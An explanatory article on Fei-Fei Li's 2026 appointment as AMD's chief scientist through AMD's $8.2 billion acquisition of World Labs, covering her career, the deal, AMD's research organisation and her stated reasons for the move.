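# Fei-Fei Li's Appointment as Chief Scientist of AMD

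## Who is Fei-Fei Li, and how did she come to join AMD?

Fei-Fei Li is a computer scientist whose best-known work is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that changed how researchers build artificial intelligence (AI). Since November 2026 she has been executive vice president and chief scientist of Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American chipmaker, reporting to its chief executive, Lisa Su. She joined as part of AMD's takeover of World Labs, the AI company she had co-founded in 2024 and ran as chief executive. AMD paid about $8.2 billion in its own stock.

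Li now holds the post of chief scientist at AMD. In early December, Hinchliffe (2026) described her in *Fei-Fei Li is settling into AMD* as a few weeks into the job. Much of the press coverage describes her appointment as still to come because it dates from the weeks between the deal's announcement in late September and its completion in mid-November. According to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026), which relays AMD's statement, her researchers will continue developing AI models and also work beside AMD's engineers, so that what they learn can influence future chips, software and systems.

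### Fei-Fei Li's career

As a teenager, Li moved from China to New Jersey, where her family ran a dry-cleaning shop. She studied physics at Princeton University, earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology, and later taught at Princeton and, from 2009, at Stanford University. She looked back on those years in a podcast interview with the historian Stephen Kotkin, recorded before AMD announced the deal. Huxiu's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026) presents the interview in Chinese.

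Li began ImageNet in the late 2000s. Most specialists in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, were then trying to write better algorithms for recognising what a photograph shows. Li thought they needed more data, because even a well-designed program could not learn enough from a few thousand pictures. Her team gathered photographs from the internet and hired online workers to check what each one showed. According to Huxiu, the collection grew to 15 million labelled images.

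From 2010 the project ran an annual contest in which programs had to sort a smaller set of photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed per photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won in 2012 by a margin that surprised the field. Their program missed the right label on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It was a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of simple connected units. Most researchers had regarded such networks as a dead end, but within a few years they dominated computer vision, and today's language models descend from the same approach.

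Hardware also contributed to that result. The Toronto group trained its network on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games, which took five to six days. ImageNet gave the researchers enough examples, and the cards made it practical to use them. Li's best-known contribution to AI therefore depended on the kind of chip AMD sells, although these chips came from AMD's main rival.

Li directed Stanford's AI laboratory from 2013 to 2018. She spent part of 2017 and 2018 on leave as chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other companies, so AMD is the second large technology company to employ her as a chief scientist. In 2019, back at Stanford, she co-founded the Institute for Human-Centered AI, which brings computer scientists together with scholars of law, policy and the humanities. Journalists often call her the "godmother of AI". Oreskovic (2026)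 traces the nickname to ImageNet in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*.

### What AMD sells and where it stands against Nvidia

AMD designs processors and sells related hardware and software. According to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026), the company lists central processors (CPUs), graphics processors (GPUs), networking equipment and software as its products for AI. Its customers include cloud companies and makers of personal computers and games consoles. Data centres bring in the most revenue.

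The important product for AI is the GPU, a processor that does many calculations in parallel, while a CPU works quickly through varied instructions a few at a time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on a screen, which means repeating the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels at once. Neural networks need enormous amounts of similar arithmetic, so the GPU has become the main chip companies use to train and run AI models. AMD calls its line of data-centre GPUs Instinct.

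Training a model means setting its internal numbers, called parameters, using data. The computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a vast number of examples. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer, an image or an action. A developer pays for a training run once, but pays for inference every time someone uses the model.

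AMD is stronger in CPUs, its core market, than in AI chips. Intel no longer overshadows it in CPUs, and its products now rate as the best in the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026), a Bloomberg report. In chips for training and running AI models, the same report ranks AMD "a distant second to Nvidia", although Su says that some of its new products can outperform Nvidia's. In late September 2026, AMD was worth roughly $1 trillion, after its share price had nearly tripled during the year, and Nvidia was worth more than $5 trillion.

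AMD is a distant second but can still attract very large orders. In February 2026 it announced that Meta, the owner of Facebook, would install up to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs. AMD also has an agreement with the AI developer Anthropic for up to 2 gigawatts of its Instinct MI450 series. The industry measures such orders by the power the equipment draws, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Both figures are maximums and give little indication of how many chips AMD has delivered.

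Nvidia was also first to sell more than chips. It bundles equipment and services with its processors so that customers can get data centres running quickly, and The Straits Times describes AMD as widening its range with the same aim. Both companies have recently added AI models and the people who make them. Around the time of the World Labs deal, Nvidia agreed to pay about $13 billion for Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

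### What World Labs makes

World Labs, based in San Francisco, builds world models. A world model generates or predicts how a scene looks and how it changes, including in response to actions. The language models behind most chatbots work mainly from text. Developers of world models instead use material such as video of the three-dimensional world, hoping the model will capture how objects behave. Oreskovic gives the example of a bouncing ball. Text can describe a bounce in any number of ways, but a robot that has to catch the ball needs to predict where it will be.

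Li calls the goal spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, generate, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. She does not regard language as the root of intelligence. In the interview that Huxiu presents, she cites the sea creatures that first sensed light some 500 million years ago and began to tell predators from prey. The comparison helps explain her choice of research but does not prove her view, since engineers need not develop abilities in the same order as evolution.

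The company's first product, Marble, turns text, pictures or video into a three-dimensional scene that a user can explore. Its successor, Atlas, predicts what a place would look like from a new viewpoint, and came out in September 2026, the month of the AMD deal. World Labs also develops technology for training robots in simulation. *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (Gibson, 2026) describes the company's work in the terms AMD used when it announced the purchase, and places it in physical AI, the industry's name for AI that controls or simulates things in the physical world, such as robots and vehicles.

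World Labs has competition in world models. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, launched AMI Labs in March 2026 to work on them. Nvidia has built its own and has partnered with other companies, including Wayve, which develops self-driving software. AMD was thus buying into a field where its larger rival was already active and nobody yet knows whose approach will work best.

### From partner to owner

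AMD and World Labs were technical partners before the takeover. World Labs (2026) dates the partnership to 2025, when engineers from both companies began to optimise the training and inference of its models on AMD's GPUs, rewriting the software so that the same models would run faster or take up less memory. In January 2026 Su and Li appeared together at CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas. They showed Marble running inference faster on AMD chips, according to Zhang (2026), in *用时46天，AMD正式收购李飞飞创办的World Labs*.

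A month later World Labs raised $1 billion from investors including AMD and its competitor Nvidia. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD on the investment, also names the design-software company Autodesk, the fund manager Fidelity, Emerson Collective and the Singaporean internet group Sea as investors. Chipmakers often invested in companies that used their chips in 2026, but World Labs had not yet committed to either chipmaker.

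AMD had already been a shareholder for some time. When World Labs launched publicly in September 2024, it named AMD's venture-capital arm among its backers, so Li's description of Su as an early investor is fair. In *Investing in World Labs*, AMD said it would continue the partnership as World Labs expanded its work on Instinct GPUs. The two companies would together tune World Labs' workloads (the mix of calculation, memory use and data movement that a program requires of a chip), and AMD would help World Labs reach customers through cloud companies.

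In July, World Labs bought SceniX, a start-up whose software trains robots in realistic virtual worlds, and gained a group of robotics specialists. As a result, AMD's acquisition two months later included both models that create scenes and tools for training robots in them.

The companies announced the takeover on 28 September. Su told Bloomberg that AMD wanted access to the talent Li had assembled, and that understanding the whole chain from model to chip would help AMD build better systems. Li explained her reasons the same day in an open letter, "To Seek a Newer World", and in a post on X. She said that her company needed more and more computing power, and that AI without a dedicated hardware effort is "hobbled in efficiency".

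AMD expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year, once regulators had approved it. It took 46 days. Sources disagree about the closing date because the sale took legal effect on Friday 13 November, but AMD announced it on Monday 16 November, and many reports give the later date. Zhang found the earlier date in a filing that AMD made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator.

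### The terms of the deal

AMD paid entirely in its own shares, issuing 14,978,322 of them to the former owners of World Labs. Kwon (2026), in *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략*, also takes this figure from the filing. The deal was valued at about $8.2 billion, or roughly $547 a share, but the value of the former owners' stock still changes with AMD's share price. On the day of the announcement in November, the shares fell by more than 5% at one point, during a general decline in chip stocks. A fall of that size would take some $400 million off a holding worth $8.2 billion.

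The price was less than 1% of AMD's market value in late September, but Zhang ranks the deal as the second-largest acquisition in the company's history, after its 2022 purchase of Xilinx, a maker of reprogrammable chips.

The price was even larger relative to the size of World Labs, at about $117 million for each of its roughly 70 employees, including those who came from SceniX. The company's value had also risen quickly. When World Labs announced itself publicly in September 2024, it had raised $230 million, and press reports valued it at just over $1 billion. Such a price for a two-year-old company suggests that AMD was paying mainly for a research team and what it might do next, which fits Su's emphasis on talent.

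AMD and Nvidia had both invested in World Labs before AMD bought it. If Nvidia kept its stake until the deal closed, it received AMD shares in exchange and became a part-owner of its closest challenger. Its holding would be tiny, because all the shares AMD issued for World Labs come to less than 1% of AMD.

Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall, who founded World Labs with Li, joined AMD with her, and the three lead the World Labs team there. World Labs described the group they are to form as a "frontier research organization", one that works on the most advanced models, and committed it to widely accessible open models and to work on hardware and software.

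## What is her job, and what AI research did AMD already do?

Li leads AMD Research, the company's long-term research arm, and reports to Su. She does not run chip design, which belongs to another division. AMD announced this split on 8 December 2026, about three weeks after she started, when it reorganised its senior management. The announcements in September and November had given her title and reporting line but had not named any existing part of AMD that she would run.

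### What AMD has said about the post

The December announcement put Li in charge of AMD Research in addition to the rank she already held, according to *Mark Papermaster升任AMD总裁兼CTO 李飞飞任执行副总裁兼首席科学家* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian News carried on 东方财富网. Johnson and Mildenhall, who lead the World Labs team with her, know its projects well, so sharing the leadership could free her to spend time on the rest of AMD's research. AMD has not said whether the World Labs team is now part of AMD Research or separate from it.

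Hinchliffe connects Li's work to a wider plan to turn AMD "from a chip company to an AI platform company", meaning one that sells chips, software and models that work together. Both that plan and AMD's hope that her researchers will influence its future chips are statements of intent. AMD has not said how much influence they will have. For example, it could give Li a vote whenever executives approve a new design, or it could simply invite her researchers to meetings.

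AMD has also not published a budget or headcount for AMD Research, or a list of the people who report to Li. It has not said how many GPUs her researchers may use, which matters because training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, and AMD could otherwise sell those chips. Li keeps her professorship at Stanford, and AMD has not explained how she will divide her time. On 7 December she told a conference audience that she was still getting her accounts set up, so it is too early to expect results.

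### Who controls chips and software

The December reorganisation also changed the jobs of several executives whose decisions will affect what Li can do.

| Executive | Post in December 2026 | Responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | Executive vice president and chief scientist | AMD Research; the World Labs team, with Johnson and Mildenhall |
| Mark Papermaster | President and chief technology officer | Long-term technical direction and coordination of product roadmaps |
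| Vamsi Boppana | Executive vice president, AI | GPU business, architecture, chip design and systems engineering |
| Jeff Wittich | Senior vice president, data-centre GPUs | The Instinct business, under Boppana |
| Anush Elangovan | Senior vice president | Central Software Engineering |
| Dan McNamara | Executive vice president, data-centre solutions | Servers and networking |

A roadmap is a chipmaker's schedule of future products, fixed years ahead because chips take years to design. When Papermaster joined AMD as technology chief in 2011, he took charge of the roadmaps and all research and development, according to Evertiq's *AMD appoints Senior Vice President and CTO* (2011). He keeps the technology post now that he is also president, according to a summary of AMD's filing to the stock-market regulator in 东方财富网's *超威半导体：CTO Papermaster升任总裁 数据中心业务负责人Norrod将退休* (2026). Li reports to Su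 instead of to him. This gives AMD Research direct access to the chief executive, but it also means that Li runs a separate organisation from Papermaster, who still coordinates the roadmap.

Boppana has the most direct control over AI chips. His enlarged division covers GPU architecture (the overall plan of how a chip's parts work together), detailed design, and the larger systems that hold the chips. David Wang, who led GPU engineering, and Forrest Norrod, who ran the data-centre division, both plan to retire in 2027. Norrod will advise on networking and systems until September of that year.

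Wittich joined at the start of December from Ampere Computing, a server processor maker, where he was co-chief executive. His job is to carry out the roadmap and get more customers using Instinct, according to 杨 (2026) in *前 Ampere 联席 CEO 出任 AMD 数据中心 GPU 业务负责人*. He therefore has reason to protect delivery dates, while a research chief may want late changes.

Li's research would change an AMD chip only if Boppana's engineers adopted it and Papermaster fit it into the roadmap. Su could overrule either of them.

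### What AMD Research does

Alan Lee founded AMD Research and left the company 15 years later. APH Networks' *Head Of AMD’s Influential Research Group Leaves Amid Other Exec Changes*, which reproduces a report by the trade publication CRN, credits the group with crucial contributions to AI, high-performance computing and advanced memory. When Lee announced his departure, it was unclear whether AMD had chosen a successor.

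The group's work on supercomputers shows how research can reach a product. From 2012 the US Department of Energy paid AMD to study designs for exascale machines, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. In 2015 AMD's researchers published a proposal for a processor combining CPU and GPU circuits in one package, with memory stacked close by. In most computers then, the two kinds of processor had separate memories, and copying data between them took time and energy.

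AMD launched a chip along those lines, the Instinct MI300A, in December 2023. It powers El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which became the fastest in the world in November 2024. AMD Research can therefore influence what the company sells, but this idea took eight years to go from publication to product. A government agency also paid for early work, and national laboratories were ready to buy the result.

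AMD Research also makes tools for other researchers. It contributed a model of AMD's GPUs to gem5, a free program that simulates computer hardware. University researchers use gem5 to test ideas for new chips because most of them can't afford to make even one experimental chip.

Much of this work is computer architecture, but Li has spent her career on data and models, so she will depend on the group's engineers for knowledge of circuits and memory. She and the World Labs team can tell the engineers what new kinds of models require from a chip, which hardware researchers otherwise have to learn from customers or guess.

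### The AI teams AMD had already bought

AMD built much of its AI software and model expertise by buying companies. Nod.ai, Silo AI and MK1 joined the AI group that Boppana leads. Each dealt with a different obstacle to using AMD's GPUs.

Nod.ai, which AMD bought in October 2023, worked on compilers. A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a particular chip. AMD (2023) highlighted the team's contributions to two open-source projects, Torch-MLIR and IREE. Torch-MLIR converts models written in PyTorch, the most widely used software for building neural networks, into a form that does not depend on any one chip. IREE can then turn that form into code for a specific processor.

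Such tools are important to AMD because developers wrote so much AI software for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has offered CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, since 2007. AMD's open-source counterpart, ROCm, arrived almost a decade later. A good compiler lets a developer move a model to AMD's hardware without rewriting it by hand. Before appointing Li, AMD had already promoted a founder of a small AI company it acquired. Elangovan, the co-founder and former chief executive of Nod.ai, now runs AMD's Central Software Engineering department.

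AMD made a much larger purchase when it agreed in July 2024 to pay about $665 million in cash for Silo AI, a Helsinki company with some 300 AI scientists and engineers. Silo AI built AI systems for businesses such as the insurer Allianz and the engine-maker Rolls-Royce. AMD (2024) said Peter Sarlin, Silo AI's co-founder and chief executive, would continue to lead the team and report to Boppana.

The company had also trained language models on AMD's GPUs, which few teams had done at the time. It used LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with more than 12,000 AMD Instinct chips. With researchers at the University of Turku, it trained Poro, a model with 34 billion parameters that handles Finnish, English and computer code. There is too little Finnish text to train a model of that size well, so the researchers added a large amount of English. Poro did better in Finnish than earlier models trained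 on Finnish alone. A second family of models, Viking, covered more Nordic languages.

Silo AI continued to publish models under AMD's ownership. In 2025, it and its university partners released Poro 2, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They built it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 models in Finnish, which takes far less computing than training from scratch. AMD therefore had researchers training and releasing large models before World Labs' researchers joined, though much of Poro 2's ability comes from Meta's original training.

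In November 2025, AMD completed its purchase of MK1, a company in Mountain View, California, that made inference faster. MK1's main product, Flywheel, uses the memory in Instinct GPUs efficiently. Memory often limits a language model's speed because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for every new token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Flywheel was already in heavy use when AMD bought it, processing more than a trillion tokens a day, according to Chowdhry (2025), in *AMD Completes Acquisition Of MK1 To Strengthen High-Speed AI Inference Capabilities*.

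AMD has continued to buy inference technology since then, including the chip start-up Taalas, whose designs AMD plans to bring into its accelerator roadmap.

### The models AMD trained itself

AMD also has its own researchers who train models, separately from the companies it bought. In September 2024 they released AMD-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, which they trained in six days on 16 Instinct GPUs. The model is too small to be much use as a chatbot, but it can speed up a larger model. It quickly predicts the next few tokens, and the larger model checks them all at once instead of producing each token separately, which saves time when the predictions are correct.

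In March 2025 AMD released Instella, a language model with 3 billion parameters. AMD researchers trained it on about 4 trillion tokens using 128 Instinct MI300X GPUs. They published the parameters, the training code and details of the data, so that others could study how they had made the model as well as run it. The licence allowed only research use. In AMD's tests, Instella beat earlier models that were equally open and came close to some open-weight models of similar size from Meta and Alibaba, which had not released their training data.

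Other AMD models generate images. AMD trained one of them, Nitro-T, in less than a day on 32 GPUs. Nitro-T turns a written description into a flat image, unlike Marble's three-dimensional scenes.

These projects were useful to AMD even if few people used the models. They gave outside developers a worked example of training on Instinct, and they exposed faults in AMD's software that its engineers could then fix. But they were small. AMD trained Instella on 128 GPUs, while Meta used more than 16,000 Nvidia GPUs to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. A run on 128 GPUs will not reveal many of the problems that come with using thousands, such as chips that fail midway or networks that cannot move data fast enough. Li's arrival would mark a larger change if AMD let her team train on thousands of GPUs.

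### What a chief scientist can do

A chief scientist's job can range from running a laboratory with hundreds of staff to mainly advising executives and speaking at conferences. The closest comparison for Li is Bill Dally, who left his post as chair of Stanford's computer science department to become Nvidia's chief scientist in 2009.

Nvidia's research group then had about a dozen people, most of whom worked on ray tracing, a way of drawing realistic light and shadow by calculating the paths of individual rays. Under Dally, it grew to more than 400 people and worked on subjects from circuit design to robotics. Some teams tried to improve Nvidia's chips, and others looked for new uses that would increase demand for them.

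One of its best-known successes began around 2010, when Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, told Dally over breakfast about a Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a neural network on images from YouTube. The network learned to recognise cats. Dally thought GPUs could do the job with far less equipment, so he asked Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia researcher, to work with Ng's group. They did it with 48 GPUs. The software from that project grew into cuDNN, a library of ready-made routines for neural networks, which Nvidia released in 2014. The main programs for building AI models came to rely on it.

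Researchers in Dally's laboratory also helped develop the ray-tracing circuits that Nvidia put into its graphics cards in 2018. Jonah Alben, not Dally, ran GPU engineering. It was a separate organisation, much as Boppana's is at AMD, and the researchers had to persuade the product engineers that an idea was worth the space on the chip.

Li's previous post as a chief scientist was closer to product development. In late 2016 Google Cloud created a machine-learning group and recruited her to lead it with Jia Li, Snap's former head of research. Their main product was Cloud AutoML, which Google introduced in January 2018. It let companies without AI specialists make their own image-recognition models. A retailer, for instance, could upload labelled photographs of its stock and get back a model that sorted new pictures into the same categories.

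AutoML took a model that Google had already trained on a large set of images and adapted it to the customer's photographs, so a small collection was often enough. It could also search automatically for a network design that suited the task, a technique that came from Google Brain, a separate research group. About a year after Li arrived, her team had turned other people's research into a product that customers could buy. That pace is possible for software on Google's own computers, which the company can update at any time, but not for a chip. In December 2017, Li also announced a new Google AI centre in Beijing.

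Li left Google soon after a dispute over Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage. In spring 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw. The New York Times then published emails in which Li had urged colleagues not to mention AI in publicity about the contract, because she expected the press to seize on it. She told the newspaper that working on weaponising AI was against her principles. In June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud division, told staff that the company would not renew the contract.

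Li returned to Stanford that autumn, and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University took over her work. Google said she had always planned to go back when her leave ended. Because she stayed at Google for less than two years, her time there is better evidence that she can turn research into a product than that she can build a corporate laboratory over many years.

Li does not control chip design at AMD, but she could still influence it, as Dally did from a similar position. He had years to build a large staff, and product engineers who were willing to use his laboratory's ideas. AMD has confirmed that Li has a research division and direct access to Su, who can provide money and settle disputes between departments. It has not confirmed a budget that lasts several years, a reserved supply of GPUs or a say in the roadmap before engineers fix a design. Those three things would give her the most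 influence. AMD has also not said whether the researchers behind Instella and Poro 2 will move to Li's organisation. If they stay in Boppana's, the company will have separate groups training models under different executives.

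## How has Li explained the move?

When AMD and World Labs announced their deal on 28 September 2026, Li gave her four main reasons for joining AMD. She thinks AI has to learn from more than language, and that engineers should develop models and chips together. She said World Labs needed more computing power and engineering support, and that she had long known and respected Lisa Su. In November she talked mostly about developing models and chips together. By December, after the deal had closed, she focused on Su and AMD's growth, and would not say what AMD had seen in her company.

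Li's statements are good evidence of how she wants people to understand the move, but weaker evidence of why she made it. She made most of them after she had agreed to the sale. As a co-founder, she presumably received some of the AMD shares that paid for World Labs, and executives choose their words carefully while a deal awaits approval.

### The announcement

In AMD's press release, Li said the next generation of AI "requires close collaboration across model research, systems and compute". Compute means computing power, and systems are the machines, networks and software that make many chips work together. She said AMD would give her team the resources and engineering expertise to speed up its research, and a chance to help define the infrastructure that AI will need. Press offices often write or edit such quotations, so the essay she published that day is a better guide to her thinking.

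Li published the essay, "To Seek a Newer World", in her Substack newsletter and on X. The title comes from Tennyson's "Ulysses", in which an old king asks his crew to set sail with him again. Li wrote that she had built World Labs on the belief that language alone is not enough to develop models. "The universe isn't made up of words, it's made of real things," she said, in a passage Oreskovic quotes.

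That belief explains why she founded World Labs better than why she sold it. AMD helped connect the two when it said, in a press release Gibson reproduces, that demands on computing equipment become more varied as AI spreads into robotics and simulation. A chipmaker preparing for those demands has a reason to employ people who build such models, and they may want a say in the chips they use.

Li also said the sale grew out of work the two companies were already doing. Their "deep technical partnership" had begun the year before, and as the teams worked together they saw "what a natural fit" it would be to combine. She called Su a great friend and an early investor. 财联社's *李飞飞正式加入AMD* (2026) dates the partnership to 2015, but that must be a mistake for 2025, because World Labs did not exist until 2024.

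In its own explanation that day, World Labs said that to move faster it had to work on "scaling our efforts, scaling our reach, and getting closer to the hardware". "Reach" probably means customers and outside developers, and AMD had far more of both.

Li put more weight on computing power when she and Su spoke to Bloomberg Television. 凤凰网科技's *AMD为何82亿美元收购World Labs？* (2026) reports the interview in Chinese. As World Labs grew, Li said, so did its ambitions and its need for computing power. She said that joining forces with AMD could set off a flywheel between software and hardware, in which progress on one side speeds up the other. For example, engineers running a new model might find that a chip spends too much time waiting for data. If they fix that in the next chip, researchers can train a larger model on it, which may expose another bottleneck. Chips take far longer to change than software,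 so the two sides advance at very different speeds.

### "Hobbled in efficiency"

In the most quoted line of her essay, Li wrote, "Without having a focused hardware effort, AI is hobbled in efficiency. And scale." She added that "for our purposes" AI also "remains trapped in the digital world".

The Next Web used a shorter version of Li's statement in a headline, *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'* (Dina, 2026). The article itself also quotes the words "And scale" and her condition, which limits the claim to what happens when nobody makes a serious effort on hardware. Someone who saw only the headline would think Li was judging today's AI in general.

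Efficiency here means how much useful work a model does for a given amount of energy, time or money. Scale could mean the size of the models a developer can train or the number of people the developer can serve. A hardware problem can affect efficiency and scale to different degrees. For instance, a chip might run a small model cheaply but be a poor choice for a large one if thousands of these chips cannot exchange data quickly enough.

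The remark about the digital world concerns World Labs more directly. Its models can already produce a convincing room on a screen, but Li also wants AI to act in real rooms. A robot has to react quickly and may run on a battery, so it needs hardware that can run a capable model with little delay or power. Li did not state this argument in the quoted passage, but it is the most likely meaning of her sentence linking hardware to getting AI out of the digital world.

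She also did not say who has to make the hardware effort. If she meant the industry as a whole, hardly anyone would disagree, and the condition is already met, because Nvidia, AMD and others spend heavily on designing AI chips. The claim is much stronger if she meant that every organisation building advanced models needs its own hardware effort, even one that can buy excellent chips from someone else.

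Li said "for our purposes" while explaining why her company was joining a chipmaker, which suggests that she had at least World Labs in mind. If so, she thought World Labs would fall short of its goals by remaining only a customer and partner of chipmakers. She doesn't necessarily think every AI company should merge with one.

### Two interviews from before the deal

Li gave two interviews before AMD announced the purchase, but they came out in October and can be mistaken for part of her explanation. One was with Dawn Nakagawa of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. The headline of a Chinese version, 智能纪元AGI's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), presents the interview as Li's first words from AMD, and the opening says she has just become the company's chief scientist. The article later says the conversation took place before the acquisition. She did not take up the post until the following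 month.

The other was her podcast interview with Stephen Kotkin for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. According to Huxiu, it came out on 21 October, more than three weeks after the deal became public.

Both interviews are still useful because they show what Li said publicly before she had to explain a sale. She may already have been in talks with AMD, but her audience did not know that.

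Li had clearly formed her argument about language by the time she spoke to Kotkin. She told Nakagawa that solving most of spatial intelligence would take a machine that could work out the whole three-dimensional scene behind any flat photograph, or build such a scene from a sentence.

Li sees action, whether by a person, an animal or a robot, as the deepest purpose of that ability. She also told Nakagawa that people could gain a kind of embodied intelligence through smart glasses and headsets, so AI would not need a robot's body to be useful in physical surroundings. When she complained in her September essay that AI was "trapped in the digital world", she was therefore continuing an argument she had already been making. She added the claim that getting AI out of the digital world requires a hardware effort.

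She had also been crediting hardware with much of AI's progress. She told Nakagawa that Nvidia's GPUs were one of three ingredients in the 2012 breakthrough, along with ImageNet's data and neural networks. Her belief in the importance of chips therefore does not by itself explain why she chose AMD.

### On stage with Su in Austin

After the announcement, Li and Su first appeared together in public at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in Austin, Texas. 智东西 first reported the event in *547亿元收购后首次同台！李飞飞对话苏姿丰，详解统一世界模型Atlas* (2026) on the morning of 12 November, Beijing time. It was still the evening of 11 November in Texas, two days before the sale took legal effect, so Li was speaking as AMD's incoming chief scientist.

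Li began with a talk about Atlas, World Labs' latest model. She said robotics researchers need a good way to represent a robot's surroundings, a way to predict the effects of its actions, and simulations to make up for a shortage of real-world data. She showed robots that had trained entirely in simulation and then worked in the real world without further training. Her team was still testing how much Atlas could contribute to this kind of work, so the demonstration is better evidence of World Labs' goals than of Atlas's current abilities in robotics.

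Peter Stone, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, then interviewed Li and Su. A Chinese transcript appears in 雷峰网's *李飞飞对话苏姿丰*. Stone asked Li how joining AMD would expand what World Labs could do, and what the two could now build.

Li began by praising what Su had done for AMD and for computing since the two met about ten years earlier. She then said that the relationship between building models and computing had changed fundamentally. When people ask her what AI is, she tells them that AI is compute and compute is AI.

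By this slogan, Li probably meant only that researchers can no longer design a leading model without thinking about the machines that will run it. Read more broadly, the slogan leaves out a good deal. In her own account of 2012, computing power was only one of three ingredients, and she made her name with another, data.

Her next remark supports that interpretation. She said that hardware and software now have to develop through co-design, which means designing models, software and hardware together so that each suits the others. For example, a model's designers might use less precise numbers because a chip can process them faster, and the chip's designers might add memory because new models have to keep more of a scene available at once. Co-design is a fuller version of the "close collaboration" in her press-release statement, and it was the main reason she gave in Austin.

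Li also told the students in the audience that science was entering an age of "team science", and that World Labs and AMD could achieve more by combining their strengths. She had made a similar point in September about resources and engineering depth, but she now attributed the need to a change in how research works instead of to something her company lacked. She did not name a product or project that the merger would make possible, and may not have been free to discuss any while the deal was still open.

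She was more generous about language than she had been in her essay. She said models that work with language and images would play a growing part in robotics, and that some of the latest results were breathtaking, but she did not think anyone had solved the whole problem. As a researcher, she found it a little nerve-racking to decide which direction to bet on, although several looked promising and it might be possible to combine them. She did not connect this uncertainty to the sale. Still, a company of AMD's size can pursue several approaches at once more easily than a start-up of 70 people, which could be one practical benefit of joining it.

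After Li argued that universities need far more computing power, Stone asked Su what AMD could do about it. Su joked that the question should go to AMD's chief scientist, then answered it herself. A month later, Li passed a question to Su.

### After the closing

To celebrate the completed purchase, Su visited World Labs' office and cut a cake, and World Labs released an AI-generated video in which Su wore a World Labs jacket and Li wore an AMD one. In her official statement, Su took a similar position to Li's in Austin, saying that building the infrastructure for the next generation of AI meant optimising computing platforms and models together, 财联社 reported.

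Li talked about the sale again on 7 December, at the Fortune Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, asked her what AMD had seen in World Labs. According to Hinchliffe, Li replied, "You'd have to ask Lisa."

By then Su had answered that question several times. She had cited talent to Bloomberg in September, and she told the audience in Austin that hardware takes years to optimise, so AMD benefits from knowing early what programs will need from it. Li could easily have repeated either answer. By declining, she avoided speaking for her new boss and having to explain in public why her own company was worth $8.2 billion.

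Li called the acquisition "quite a natural event", which recalls the "natural fit" in her essay. She said that she had known Su for many years and had always respected Su's work. She was also impressed by AMD's "breathtaking growth". Her relationship with Su is the reason she has given most consistently, in September, November and December. It helps explain why she was comfortable selling to AMD, though outsiders can check little of it.

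In September Li also talked a lot about what World Labs would get from AMD, such as computing power and engineering support. In December the conversation was more about what AMD would become, and her work was now part of turning it into an AI platform company. That change is predictable for someone who has moved from running the smaller company to being an executive of the larger one. Hinchliffe's account is a short newsletter item that quotes only a few of Li's remarks, so it does not show that she had dropped her technical reasons.

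Kahn also asked whether the turmoil at Nvidia left an opening for AMD. Hinchliffe describes "incredible upheaval" at Nvidia and mentions a lawsuit in which shareholders allege that the board breached its duties by rehiring co-founder Jensen Huang. Li did not answer directly. She said "this world is big enough for more than one type of hardware" and for more than one type of model, and called AMD one of the most important players in the field.

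Li's reply resembles what Su had told the roboticists in Austin, that models will come in many sizes and so must the computers that run them. She does not predict that AMD will overtake Nvidia or profit from its difficulties. Her argument also suits AMD's position as a distant second in AI chips, because AMD does not have to persuade customers to abandon Nvidia if it can persuade them that they need more than one supplier.

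### Why sell instead of staying partners?

Li's reasons make a good case for World Labs to work closely with a chipmaker, but they do less to explain why a chipmaker had to own it. World Labs already had a partnership with AMD, and the $1 billion it had raised in February could buy a lot of computing power. Her belief that language is not enough had guided World Labs since its founding as an independent company.

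The flywheel comes closest to an argument for ownership. A partner usually works with chips that already exist or are nearly finished. To influence a design early, researchers need to see confidential plans years ahead, and AMD had reason to be careful about showing those to a company in which Nvidia had also invested. Ownership removes much of that difficulty and lets World Labs work on models for future AMD hardware with less fear that a change of partner will waste the effort. Li has not made this argument explicitly, but it fits her call for co-design and her company's wish to get "closer to the hardware".

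The price probably mattered too. Li's four reasons are all about research and people, as one would expect from a scientist writing to colleagues and customers, but World Labs' investors also had to find the offer attractive. They exchanged stakes in a two-year-old company, whose technology was still unproven in robotics, for AMD shares they could eventually sell.

World Labs gave up some freedom in return. As an independent company with money from both AMD and Nvidia, it could choose whichever chips suited its next model. Li now works for AMD, and if her researchers find that a rival's chip runs their models better, AMD will want them to help it catch up before they consider switching.

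## Is AI "hobbled in efficiency" without a hardware effort?

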